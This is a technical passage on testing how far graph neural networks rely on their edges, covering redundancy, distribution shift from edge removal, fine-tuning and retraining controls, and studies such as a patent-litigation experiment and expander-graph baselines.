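A high score means a lot of signal already passes through the edge's endpoints, so the edge's own share should be small.

*Lethe* tested this on a GCN with two datasets of products that customers buy together (Photos and Computers) and one of citations (DBLP). The rank correlation is between an edge's WalkCentrality and the rise in training loss when that edge is removed. The last two columns give the median distance that the endpoints' representations moved when an edge was removed.

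| Dataset | Rank correlation with loss increase | Movement, low-scoring edges | Movement, high-scoring edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | −0.989 | 0.309 | 0.060 |
| Computers | −0.993 | 0.274 | 0.042 |
| DBLP | −0.989 | 0.289 | 0.056 |

Removing an edge that lies on many paths does less harm, which *Lethe* attributes to the rest of the graph compensating for the missing edge. The paper's appendix does not state whether the models were frozen or retrained after removal, but its notation for endpoint movement compares one representation function on two graphs, which suggests a frozen model. The correlations concern training loss, so they may not hold for validation loss.

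The correlations may have another explanation. In a GCN, edges between high-degree nodes have small coefficients, so removing one takes away little signal even if no other path replaces it. Comparing edges with equal coefficients would help separate this effect from redundancy.

WalkCentrality also doesn't check whether another path exists. In the four-node graph from the opening section, with two layers, a–b scores 1.91 and c–d scores 2.03, even though a–b has a detour through c and c–d is d's only edge. The score measures how much signal flows around an edge, which often accompanies redundancy but doesn't guarantee it.

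### Circuits before and after condensation

In August 2026, Senthil Kumar published circuit condensation, a method for making a language model's behaviour depend on fewer edges. Each round ranks the remaining edges by estimated importance and removes the lowest-ranked, at first 30% of them. It then trains a small set of added weights so that the edges left reproduce the original model's outputs. If task accuracy or general language performance falls too far, the procedure undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

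Senthil Kumar applied this to eight models and four tasks, and compared each condensed circuit with an equally accurate circuit from the unmodified model. He switched off the edges of each circuit one at a time and counted an edge as individually important if accuracy fell by at least 5 percentage points. He also removed each entire condensed circuit, leaving the rest of the model intact, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random edges. The table gives medians.

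| Task | Individually important edges, before condensation | After condensation | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, circuit removed | Accuracy, random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the right name | 0% | 15% | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Matching verb to subject | 0% | 4% | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Repeating a word pair | 0% | 12% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Completing Python documentation | 0% | 3% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

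Even after condensation, most edges fail the single-edge test, but removing them together destroys the behaviour. On the name task, removing them together gives a score of 0.52, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. As with the four-edge route in the previous section, removing random sets of the same size did far less damage.

The zeros before condensation do not prove that every edge had a backup, because those circuits often contained hundreds of edges and each may have contributed too little to cross the 5-point threshold. Circuit size clearly matters. In condensed circuits with at most eight edges, the median share of individually important edges was 100%, while in the largest documentation circuit no edge crossed the threshold alone.

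Small circuits can be tested more thoroughly. Senthil Kumar tried every subset of edges in 19 circuits of up to 13 edges, 5,952 subsets in all. Eleven circuits had no smaller subset that preserved the behaviour. In the worst case, the procedure had kept 12 edges when three were enough.

Senthil Kumar also removed every pair of edges in the circuits from 48 runs, for 169,476 removals. Every circuit contained at least one interacting pair, and 87% of the strong pair effects were smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, which is a negative interaction. We would expect this if condensation had removed the spare routes and left edges that the model needs together. But he points out that one removal can eliminate much of the margin, leaving less for the other to reduce. A negative interaction may therefore come from the measure rather than the circuit, as in the earlier example with margins.

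### Spare edges in a particle detector

*NuGraph2 with Explainability* describes a graph in which much of the redundancy comes from how researchers built it. NuGraph2 is a GNN that identifies particles from the traces they leave in a tank of liquid argon. Each node is a "hit", a deposit of energy at a certain wire and time. Delaunay triangulation links nearby hits into triangles, so the edges reflect geometry and may have no physical meaning. An isolated hit can become a hub, linked to all the hits along a particle's track.

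The researchers first ran GNNExplainer on an event the model had misclassified, and it gave nearly all edges similar importance. Removing the edges it selected gave a score of 0.962, where 1 means the selection contained everything important. Keeping only those edges gave a score of 0.960, where a good explanation would score close to 0.

Redundant edges, which the researchers suspected had defeated the method, should push both scores towards 0. In the either-edge model, for example, the prediction survives whether one removes a or keeps only a. Two scores near 1 instead fit edges that the model needs together, or a model that fails on any heavily masked graph.

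Their pruning test is better evidence of redundancy. They limited how many edges each node could have and removed the excess, keeping a mixture of short and long edges. With a limit of 20, precision and recall did not change significantly. With a limit of 12, both fell very slightly, even though about 30% of nodes had exceeded the limit and most graphs lost about 13% of their edges. They describe their methods as post hoc, which suggests that the model was frozen, but they don't state this for the pruning test.

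Performance with randomly dropped edges did not match the original, so the graph does not have spare edges everywhere. The redundant edges seem to be mainly at nodes with many neighbours. A hub linked to every hit on a track probably receives many similar messages, and a sample of them may be enough.

### When node features carry the same information

A prediction can also survive edge removal because the node features already contain what the edges would add. In a citation graph, for example, the words in an article may reveal its subject as well as its citations do. The remedy is to treat the features as another source of information and disrupt both, using four runs of the frozen model:

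1. the intact graph and features
2. the edges removed, with the features intact
3. the features scrambled, with the edges intact
4. the edges removed and the features scrambled

The interaction formula then applies with "edges" and "features" in place of a and b. For example, removing the edges might raise the loss by 0.01, scrambling the features by 0.02, and doing both by 0.60. The interaction is then 0.57, and each source can largely replace the other. If scrambling the features alone raises the loss by 0.60 and also removing the edges raises it no further, the model may not be using the edges.

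*No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) describes several ways to disrupt the graph and the node features. The graph can be emptied, fully connected or given random edges, and the features can be blanked, replaced with noise or shuffled among the nodes. Shuffling has the advantage of keeping every feature list real, though attached to the wrong node. With noise, a frozen model may fail because it was not trained on such inputs.

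*The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) shows on synthetic data that good features can hide the value of edges. With clean features, every model was almost perfectly accurate, including a multilayer perceptron that received no edges, so the edges might have seemed useless. After the researchers shuffled the features, the perceptron's accuracy fell to chance while the GNNs remained relatively stable.

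Edges can also make features redundant. In *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (2025), replacing the real features with random noise changed a GCN's score only from 0.853 to 0.859, while two models without edges fell to near chance. In that graph, 77.7% of edges joined nodes of the same class, so a node's neighbours provided most of the class information that its features could. *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found features and edges more evenly matched on five datasets, where a model without the graph and a GNN with noise for features both performed respectably.

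Comparisons with models that never had edges, such as the perceptron, measure what each source could provide, not what a frozen model relies on.

Some features are computed from the edges, so they are certain to be redundant with them. *GraphPass* (2026) uses GNNs to choose optimizations for computer programs, with blocks of code as nodes and possible jumps between them as edges. A GCN did best with no edges, at 95.0%, while a graph attention network lost six points without them. But the models without edges still received a summary of the local graph, because the node features included the number of blocks that could follow each one and whether a block began a loop. To remove that information, an experimenter has to recompute or scramble those features along with the edges.

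## Graphs unlike those seen in training

Removing edges can sharply raise a frozen model's loss even if those edges carried no useful information. The model may fail only because the altered graph is unlike anything in its training data, a mismatch known as distribution shift. Redundancy can cause the opposite error, making an edge look unimportant even though the model uses it.

Removing edges can isolate nodes or produce molecules that could not exist. Suppressing messages leaves the graph intact, but Di Mauro and colleagues point out that it can still produce internal computations that never occurred in training.

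*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) used a version of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. The molecules average 30 atoms and 61 edges, or about 30 bonds if each bond is counted once in each direction. Removing 90% of the bonds from an average molecule leaves about three, which can join at most six atoms, so at least 24 atoms would be isolated. When the researchers gave a trained model only the fragments that make certain molecules toxic, it classified them as non-toxic, and its representations of them were closer to those of non-toxic molecules.

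### One layer, step by step

Suppose a node has ten neighbours and adds up their messages. Nine neighbours always send 1, and the tenth sends 0 or 2 equally often. The right answer is whatever the tenth sends. Training has fitted the next layer to subtract 9 from the sum, which gives the right answer every time.

Removing three of the constant edges lowers the sum by 3, but the next layer still subtracts 9. Every output is therefore 3 too low, and the squared error rises from 0 to 9. Removing the tenth edge, the only one that carries information about the answer, raises the squared error to only 2.

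| Edges removed | Loss of the frozen model | Loss after refitting the number subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Three constant edges | 9 | 0 |
| The informative edge | 2 | 1 |
| The informative edge and two constant ones | 10 | 1 |

The last column shows the loss from missing information. The rest of the frozen model's loss comes from the change in the size of the sum and equals the square of the average change. In the bottom row, for example, the sum falls by 3 on average, which accounts for 9 of the frozen model's loss of 10.

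If the next layer also set negative numbers to zero, as many networks do, removing three constant edges would make that layer output 0 for every example. The node would still receive the informative message, but the message would no longer affect the prediction.

The increase in loss also depends on the aggregator. With a sum, deleting edges and suppressing them raise the loss by the same amount. If the node instead averaged its messages and the next layer were fitted to match, deleting three constant edges would raise the loss by only 0.18, because the average would hardly change, while suppressing them would still raise it by 9.

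Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that a classifier with a low error rate is accurate on typical graphs, but that its error rate guarantees little about graphs that rarely or never occur. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) says that the output of GNN classifiers often varies in spurious ways around a given graph, and that a search for changes that flip the prediction may exploit this. Results from edges found by searching for the most damaging removal are therefore more suspect than results from edges chosen in advance.

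### When removal changes the right answer

ΔL compares the new prediction with the old label, which may be wrong for the altered graph even if that graph resembles those in the training data. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) built two synthetic datasets in which the label depends on whether a graph contains a certain shape, a triangle in one and a pentagon in the other. They made each graph without the shape by generating one that had it and removing a random edge from each copy of the shape. Such graphs make up half of each dataset, so they are common in the training data.

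Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to "triangle" for an intact graph. The experimenter removes an edge from the graph's only triangle, and the model now assigns 99% to "no triangle". Both answers are right, but the cross-entropy against the original label rises from 0.01 to 4.61. This ΔL shows that the prediction depends on the edge, but it doesn't show that the model has become less accurate.

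The same problem can arise with real molecules. In MUTAG, researchers treat the nitro group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms, as a cause of mutations. Removing one of its bonds may leave a graph that represents a harmless compound or no possible compound, and the dataset has no label for either.

Removing an edge can make the old label wrong, depending on what the removal represents. If it only omits a link between two sensors from a traffic model's graph, the traffic is unchanged and the old label is still correct. If it represents a closed road, the traffic would change and the experimenter needs a new label. Di Mauro and colleagues measured only how far the output moves, which requires no label but doesn't measure accuracy.

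#### New answers from a simulator

Allier and colleagues cut the same random half of the connections in the trained GNN and in a simulator of the fly's visual system, so they could get new answers from the simulator for the altered graph.

They tested the GNN on one-step prediction, where it starts each time from the simulator's actual state, and on rollouts, where it starts from its own previous prediction, so errors can build up. The table gives the average correlation with the simulator after the cut.

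| Noise level in training | One step | Rollout, same noise level | Rollout, simulator without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.944 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| 0.05 | 0.989 | 0.559 | 0.945 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.129 | 0.971 |

The low rollout correlations at the same noise level probably reflect the noise itself, which no model can predict many steps ahead. Without noise in the simulator, the same two models followed the reduced circuit closely.

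This design solves the problem of outdated labels. The halved circuit is still unlike the training data, but intentionally so, because a model that had only memorized the full circuit's activity should fail. The result does not show which connections matter most, since the cut was random. The design also requires a simulator, or a real system in which the experimenter can cut the same connections.

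### Removing less, or putting something back

The simplest remedy for distribution shift is to remove fewer edges, but the experiment then measures how sensitive the model is to a small loss of structure and can easily miss redundant edges. Even a small removal can have a large effect. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) found that blanking a random 5% of the input lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 73.23% to 56.70%.

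Another remedy is to replace edges instead of deleting them. In the ten-neighbour example, the experimenter could swap three constant edges for edges from other nodes that also send 1, and the loss would stay at 0. This tests whether it matters *which* nodes the edges join, given that the node has ten neighbours. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) presents a method that searches for changes to a graph that would alter the prediction. The method can add edges and change node features as well as delete edges. This reduces the problem of unfamiliar graphs but does not fully solve it, because adding a bond, like deleting one, can make a molecule impossible.

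The experimenter can test a message's content alone by keeping the edge and replacing the message with a constant, as GraphMask does. In the example, the best constant is 1 for every edge. The loss is then 0 for the three constant edges and 1 for the informative one, as in the refitted column of the table.

### Removing a random part of the target

Robust Fidelity, the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes only a random part of the target set at a time:

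1. Select each target edge for removal with probability α, which was 0.1 in their experiments.
2. Remove the selected edges and record how far the probability of the right class falls.
3. Restore the edges, repeat with new random selections (they used 50), and average the falls.

If α is 1, this is ordinary removal of the whole target. If α is 0, the graph never changes, so the score is always zero.

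The method was tested on datasets in which a known shape determines the label. Progressively worse target sets were made from the edges of that shape by leaving out some correct edges and adding wrong ones. A good measure should fall as the target set gets worse, so its rank correlation with the number of errors should be −1.

| Dataset | GCN, whole target removed | GCN, random tenth removed | GIN, whole target removed | GIN, random tenth removed |
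|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Random partial removal gave almost perfect rankings in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, both methods ranked the target sets in exactly the reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN, which was designed for classifying whole graphs, generalizes poorly on this node classification task. The test also assumes that the models use the shape that defines the label, but a trained model may not.

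Partial removal measures the average increase in loss when about a tenth of the target is removed. This average is lower when edges are redundant. In the either-edge model from the previous section, both edges are removed together only 1% of the time, so the average increase is 0.01. In the both-edges model, at least one edge is removed 19% of the time, so the average increase is 0.19. Removing the whole target gives an increase of 1 in both models.

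### Adapting the model to missing edges

Other remedies train the model on graphs with missing edges. They differ in when this training happens and in which edges are missing.

#### Fine-tuning on randomly thinned inputs

F-Fidelity (2024) fine-tunes a copy of the trained model on examples with up to 10% of the input randomly masked. It then removes random parts of the target from the test examples and measures how much the copy's accuracy falls. By default it removes half of the target, but never more than 10% of the whole input. For a graph with 1,000 edges and a target of 400, this limit would allow 100 removals at a time, or a quarter of the target.

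The experiments used images, sensor readings and text, but no graphs. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models, in percent, when the researchers masked random parts of the input.

| Data and model | Original, intact input | Original, 10% masked | Fine-tuned, intact input | Fine-tuned, 10% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-100), ResNet | 73.23 | 41.81 | 73.10 | 72.97 |
| Boiler sensors, LSTM | 80.14 | 61.53 | 77.22 | 73.19 |
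| Sentiment of sentences (SST2), LSTM | 82.45 | 79.82 | 82.68 | 79.24 |

Fine-tuning eliminated almost all of the fall in accuracy on images, so the masked images still contained nearly all the information the classifier needed. On text, masking hardly reduced the original model's accuracy. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend testing how a model responds to random masking before choosing a method, and using the simpler removal test if accuracy hardly changes.

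Random thinning leaves some patterns of removal unfamiliar to the model. If each edge has a 10% chance of being absent, the chance that a hub with 20 edges loses all of them is 1 in 10²⁰. The limit on the total number of removals doesn't rule out such patterns, because an experimenter can stay well within it and still cut every edge of one hub. If an experiment will cut all of a hub's edges, the fine-tuning data should include graphs in which some nodes have lost most of their edges.

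#### Dropping edges during the original training

An experimenter who trains the model can drop random edges from the start of training. The frozen model has then already been trained on graphs with missing edges, so the experiment needs no adapted copy. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) similarly masked random words while fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa for each task. This did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked inputs were no longer out of distribution for the model.

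The experiment then measures how much a model trained with edge dropping relies on its edges, which may differ from how much an ordinary model does. Frequently dropping edges in training encourages the model to spread its reliance over several of them, so removing a single edge may do less damage. This remedy also has to be applied during training, so it cannot be used for a model already in use.

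#### Fine-tuning without the target edges

The most thorough adaptation removes the target edges from the training graphs too. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the original method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), for images. ROAR ranks the pixels of each image by estimated importance, replaces the top share with a fixed value in both the training and test images, and trains a new model on the result. It repeats the training five times at each removal level to account for random variation.

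GInX-Eval (2023) adapted this to graphs, but fine-tunes the existing model instead of starting again:

1. Rank each graph's edges by estimated importance.
2. Remove the top 10% from the training and test graphs.
3. Fine-tune the model on the altered training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test graphs.
5. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on.

The clearest result came from a synthetic dataset of 2,000 graphs, in which the model had to tell graphs containing grids from graphs containing small house shapes. Removing the uninformative edges before the others lowered the frozen model's accuracy, but not the fine-tuned model's. When the grid and house edges went first, accuracy fell sharply even with fine-tuning. The drop from removing uninformative edges was therefore due to distribution shift, much like the drop from removing the constant edges in the ten-neighbour example.

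On MUTAG, removing 90% of the edges, starting with those in the chemical groups thought to matter, lowered accuracy by 0.25 in the frozen model and by 0.18 after fine-tuning. The second figure is uncertain because the paper also gives a fall of 28% for what appears to be the same test. On every dataset except one, removing random edges reduced the fine-tuned model's performance about as much as removing the edges known to define the label. Amara and colleagues attribute this to correlations among edges, but the result also means the method often couldn't distinguish a good target set from a random one.

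GInX-Eval tests what a model can still learn from the rest of the graph, rather than what the frozen model relies on. This can introduce an error known as information leakage. If the experimenter removes grids from one class and houses from the other, the gaps may still reveal the class. The fine-tuned model can learn to recognize these gaps, which makes the removed edges look unimportant. Critics have found other faults in the image version. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that several studies identified problems with filling the removed pixels with a fixed value, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias linked to how blurry the importance maps are.

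Fine-tuning has not become standard in more recent work. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models to test proposed explanations. They penalized new GNNs for responding to nodes outside an explanation, then tested the GNNs on graphs with different properties from the training graphs, such as heavier molecules. An explanation's score is the percentage gain in performance over an ordinary GNN. The score is meant to identify structure that determines the label, so it doesn't measure what an existing model relies on. Also in 2026, Di Mauro and colleagues kept their models frozen and listed distribution shift as a limitation.

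### Is the adapted model still the model under study?

Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so the experimenter may be explaining a different model. *GANMEX* (2020) objects to ROAR on these grounds, arguing that because ROAR tests a series of retrained models, its results indicate which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular model uses.

F-Fidelity partly answers the objection. It fine-tunes one copy of the model with random masks, without using the target set. The copy was almost as accurate as the original on intact images. The two models also agreed on most predictions, and heat maps of the image regions behind those predictions looked similar. But the more heavily the researchers masked the inputs during fine-tuning, the less the copy agreed with the original.

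Agreement on predictions is limited evidence that two models use the same edges. The either-edge model, for example, would give the same answers if it used only edge a or only edge b. The reply is stronger for a model trained with edge dropping from the beginning, because the experimenter then tests the same model that people will use.

The frozen model's ΔL should therefore remain the main result for a claim about reliance, and an adapted copy can help to interpret it. If the loss stays high after successful fine-tuning, the removed edges probably carried information that the rest of the graph doesn't supply. If the loss returns to normal, the frozen model may have failed only because the graph was unfamiliar, or fine-tuning may have led the copy to use a substitute that the original didn't use. Adapting only a few parameters makes the second explanation less likely. In the ten-neighbour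 example, refitting a single number corrected the size of the sum but could not make the model use a new source of information.

### When a comparison set cancels the shift

Subtracting the loss caused by removing a comparison set of edges corrects for distribution shift only if both removals make the graph equally unfamiliar to the model. In the ten-neighbour example, removing the informative edge and two constant edges gives a loss of 10, and removing three constant edges from the same node gives a loss of 9. The difference, 1, is the loss due to missing information.

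If the three comparison edges instead belong to three different nodes of the same kind, each node's sum falls by only 1, so each has a loss of 1, for a total of 3. The difference from the target is now 7, although the missing information still accounts for only 1 of it. The two sets have the same number of edges and the same average message size, but the target's edges all lead to one node. A test that compares hubs' edges with edges drawn from the whole graph can go wrong in this way.

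The comparison edges should therefore be as concentrated as the target edges and leave a similar number of isolated nodes. Even then, the subtraction is exact only in simple cases like this one, with a linear model and squared error. For example, if the shift alone reduces a classifier to guessing, removing either set will lower its accuracy by the same amount, even if only the target edges carried information.

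### Checks for unfamiliar graphs

A few measurements can reveal whether a removal has taken the model outside its usual range:

- **Activation norms.** For each layer, record the length of the summed message vector at every node, before and after removal, and count how many nodes fall outside the range found in intact graphs. In the ten-neighbour example, the intact sums are 9 and 11, and removing three constant edges gives 6 and 8. A normal length is not proof of a familiar input, because the vector may point in an unusual direction.
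- **Component counts.** The counts of separate pieces and isolated nodes that help in choosing comparison sets are useful here too. A graph with n nodes and m undirected edges has at least n − m pieces, so 30 atoms with three bonds make at least 27.
- **Removal curves.** Plot the loss as random edges disappear, and do the same for edges known to be uninformative if the dataset has any. A steep rise for uninformative edges is strong evidence of distribution shift. A steep rise for random edges is harder to interpret, because some of them may matter.
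- **Scores of the remaining edges.** Some GNNs assign each edge an importance score as they make a prediction. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, found that masking some edges changes the scores of others, because the messages around them change. On a synthetic dataset, the scores of the truly important edges mostly stayed stable, so a large change in those scores would be a warning sign.

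The experimenter should also check that setting an edge's weight to zero removes the message. Amara and colleagues found that this did much less damage than deleting the edge. In one of their layer types, the message is the neighbour's representation plus a term computed from the edge weight, so the representation is still passed along when the weight is zero.

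## Retraining without the edges

A frozen model may fail without its edges even if the task doesn't require them. To test whether the task does, the experimenter trains a new model without the edges from the start and compares its performance with the original's. This retraining differs in purpose from the fine-tuning without edges in the previous section, which was a remedy for unfamiliar graphs.

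### Three differences that are easy to confuse

Let P(X, Y) be the performance of a model trained on graph X and tested on graph Y. T stands for the true edges, W for wrong ones and 0 for none. Arai and Inoue distinguish three quantities, each a difference between two measured performances:

| Quantity | Difference | What the original model is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over a model without a graph | P(T, T) − P(other model) | A different architecture that takes no graph |
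| Reliance | P(T, T) − P(T, 0) | The same trained model with its edges removed |
| Value of the structure | P(T, T) − P(0, 0), or P(T, T) − P(W, W) | The same architecture, trained again without edges or with wrong ones |

The gain includes the effect of every difference between the two architectures. For example, a graph model may read a document in smaller pieces or combine the pieces better, and would keep these advantages without any edges. Reliance mixes the effect of losing information with the effect of an unfamiliar graph. The value of the structure avoids both problems because the models differ only in their edges and each was trained on the kind of graph it is tested on.

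Subtracting the value (measured against no edges) from the reliance leaves P(0, 0) − P(T, 0), which is how much better a model performs without edges at test time if it was also trained without them. If this difference is large, most of the damage in an edge-removal experiment comes from training a model on edges and then removing them.

### The patent-litigation study

Arai and Inoue measured all three quantities in August 2026, using 1,184,527 US patents granted from 2004 to 2010. Earlier studies had reported that claim structure improves models of patents, but the ones Arai and Inoue examined had not compared correct references with random ones in an otherwise identical model. The references could plausibly help predict lawsuits, because a dependent claim adds a limitation to the claim it refers to and so can survive in court when the broader claim fails.

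In their model, a frozen language model first converts the text of each claim into 1,024 numbers. Two graph attention layers then pass messages from dependent claims to the claims they refer to. The prediction uses only the independent claims, which refer to no others, along with the patent's technology categories and the number of earlier patents it cites.

They trained this architecture with five random seeds under each of three conditions:

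- **True references.** The edges follow the text of the patent.
- **Shuffled references.** Each edge starts at the same claim as before but leads to a random claim in the same patent. Only 12.9% of the original edges survived in the test set.
- **No references.** The independent claims receive no messages, so nothing from the dependent claims reaches the prediction.

Two other models were trained on text alone. One reads all the claims as a single text, cut off at 512 tokens, and the other averages the numbers for the separate claims.

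| Quantity | Comparison | Difference in AUC-ROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | True references against single text | 0.0044 | −0.0009 to 0.0097 |
| Gain | True references against averaged claims | 0.0106 | 0.0015 to 0.0197 |
| Reliance | Edges removed at test time | 0.0055 | 0.0017 to 0.0092 |
| Reliance | Edges shuffled at test time | 0.0018 | −0.0004 to 0.0041 |
| Value | Trained with true against shuffled references | 0.0004 | −0.0031 to 0.0039 |
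| Value | Trained with true against no references | 0.0007 | −0.0035 to 0.0050 |

The graph model's gain over the text-only models seems to have little to do with the references, because the gain was almost as large when it was trained without them (0.0037 and 0.0098). All five models trained with true references depended on them and got worse when the edges were removed. But a model trained without edges recovered 0.0047 (interval 0.0012 to 0.0083) of the 0.0055 they lost.

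The trained models scored about 0.842 on average with their edges removed, slightly below the single-text model's 0.843. An experimenter who had only these two scores and the 0.8475 scored with edges intact could easily have concluded that the graph model's whole advantage came from the references.

The study does not show that the value is zero. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.0049 from shuffled references, or 0.0061 from no references. The comparison with no references could therefore have missed a value as large as the measured reliance. The estimated gap of 0.0047 between reliance and value is stronger evidence that the two differ, because its interval excludes zero.

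#### Measures that favoured the true references

Fewer than 1% of the patents went to court within five years, so a user of such a model might care mainly about the patents it ranks highest. Arai and Inoue therefore also used the area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and lift, which compares the litigation rate among the top-ranked patents with the overall rate. They compared true references with both controls for litigation within five and ten years of grant.

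True references came out ahead in all 12 of these comparisons, by 2.3% to 13.1%, but every interval included zero. The comparisons share the same test patents and the measures are correlated, so they are far from 12 independent confirmations. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 9% to 20% or more. True references also came out ahead in all 12 comparisons on the validation patents, and one interval excluded zero, but those patents had already helped to select the checkpoints. A small advantage at the top of the ranking is plausible, but confirming it would require new training runs on other patents.

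#### Patents with relatives in the training data

A patent family is a group of patents on the same or closely related inventions. About 17% of the test patents, and 45% of those that led to lawsuits, were in the same family as a patent in the training or validation set. A model might recognize such patents without learning anything general about litigation, so Arai and Inoue repeated the analysis without them.

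For patents without relatives, the value of true over shuffled references stayed small, at 0.0015 (−0.0027 to 0.0058). The value of true references over none rose from 0.0007 to 0.0041 (−0.0021 to 0.0103). Reliance was 0.0062 and no longer clearly exceeded the value of true references over none, with a difference of 0.0021 (−0.0027 to 0.0070). If the rise in that value is real, it suggests that the text of dependent claims helps a little, whichever claims the edges lead to, because the shuffled graphs also pass that text along.

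Arai and Inoue offer several reasons why the correct references might add so little. The text of a dependent claim already names the claim it refers to, and the independent claims may contain most of the relevant information. The references matter once a dispute begins, but whether one begins also depends on the owner's commercial interests. The model may also have failed to use the structure, since two layers can carry information across only two references. The result applies to this architecture and this task, and another model might benefit more from the same edges.

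### How a model comes to rely on edges it does not need

Suppose each node in a graph holds one number, and the label depends only on whether the total is positive. The edges are irrelevant. Every node has ten neighbours, and a one-layer GNN multiplies each node's own number by w₁, multiplies the sum of its neighbours' numbers by w₂, and adds up the results for all nodes. Each number enters once through its own node and ten times through neighbours, so

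output = (w₁ + 10w₂) × total

The output equals the total whenever w₁ + 10w₂ = 1. The model could ignore the edges, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, or use only the edges, with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.1. Both fit the training data equally well.

Gradient descent favours weights that rely on the edges. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2024) proves that for linear models of this kind, if every node has r neighbours and the model fits the training data perfectly, gradient descent leads to w₂ = r · w₁. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights for a given output. In the example, a unit of w₂ adds ten times as much to the output as a unit of w₁, so using the edges keeps the weights small. If the output is scaled to equal the total, w₁ is 1/101 and w₂ is 10/101, and 99% of the output comes through the edges.

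Removing every edge from the frozen model shrinks its output to 1/101 of its former size. The sign stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but the predicted probabilities move close to 0.5 and the cross-entropy rises towards that of a coin toss. A model trained without edges would learn a larger w₁ and perform as well as the original. The original model's reliance on the edges, measured by the loss, is therefore large even though the value of the structure is zero.

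If the nodes have different numbers of neighbours, irrelevant edges can do harm even when they are not removed. The model multiplies each node's number by w₁ + w₂ × degree, so nodes with many neighbours have too much influence on the output. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that in some cases a model trained on unlimited data from one kind of graph will misclassify at least a quarter of the examples from another kind, even though the labels never depend on the edges.

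They also trained the same GNN on a task like this one, first with random graphs and then with empty ones. Accuracy over ten runs averaged 94.5% with the random graphs and 97.5% with the empty ones. The model with random graphs could have matched the 97.5% by setting its weights for neighbours' messages to zero. But in a follow-up with several kinds of graph, those weights ended up larger overall than the weights for the nodes' own features. A model can therefore rely heavily on edges that lower its accuracy, in this case by 3 percentage points.

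Empty graphs also gave higher accuracy on two real datasets, Proteins and Enzymes. This is weaker evidence that the edges are irrelevant, because they may contain information that this GNN cannot use. Either way, the GNN trained with edges would have been more accurate if it had ignored them.

### Empty and meaningless graphs as baselines

Training a model on empty graphs shows whether it needs edges at all, while training it on a graph unrelated to the data shows whether it needs the *right* edges. In *Position*, a paper on the weaknesses of graph-learning benchmarks, Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) tried both on three molecular datasets from the widely used Open Graph Benchmark (OGB).

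They used an expander as the meaningless graph. An expander has few edges, but any two nodes are only a few steps apart. Theirs was a Cayley graph, built by a fixed algebraic rule that ignores the molecule's bonds and gives every node the same degree. For the empty graph, they used DeepSets, a model that processes the atoms as an unconnected set. The table gives AUC-ROC multiplied by 100, averaged over three seeds. Each pair lists the result with the real bonds first and the result with the expander second.

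| Dataset | No graph | GraphConv | GIN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOLHIV | 63.8 | 68.2 / 67.9 | 69.7 / 68.6 | 67.2 / 67.8 |
| MOLBBBP | 64.9 | 64.1 / 61.6 | 66.7 / 58.4 | 66.6 / 60.3 |
| MOLBACE | 51.8 | 63.2 / 56.9 | 53.4 / 56.9 | 53.2 / 62.8 |

The paper reports that the expander matched or beat the real bonds in five of the nine comparisons. That count is generous, because the expander had the higher average in only three. Three seeds are also very few for results this variable, with one of the standard deviations on MOLBACE reaching 12.4 points.

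On MOLHIV, the models with real bonds beat the model without a graph by 3.4 to 5.9 points, and the models with the expander beat it by 4.0 to 4.8 points. Exchanging messages between atoms seems to help on this dataset, but it seems to hardly matter which atoms exchange them.

On MOLBBBP, models trained with the real bonds scored 2.5 to 8.4 points higher than models trained with the expander, but the expander models also scored lower than the model with no graph. Compared with no graph, the real bonds changed the score by only −0.8 to +1.8 points. Wrong edges can harm a model, so comparing only against wrong edges can exaggerate the value of the right ones. A careful experiment trains one control with wrong edges and another with no edges, as Arai and Inoue did. It should also build a separate edge-free control for each architecture, whereas the OGB comparison used a single DeepSets model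 for all three.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend that every new graph benchmark include well-tuned baselines that use only the node features, or that connect nodes based only on feature similarity. Without such baselines, a high score on the benchmark is no evidence that the graph contributed to it.

### Retraining once for each edge

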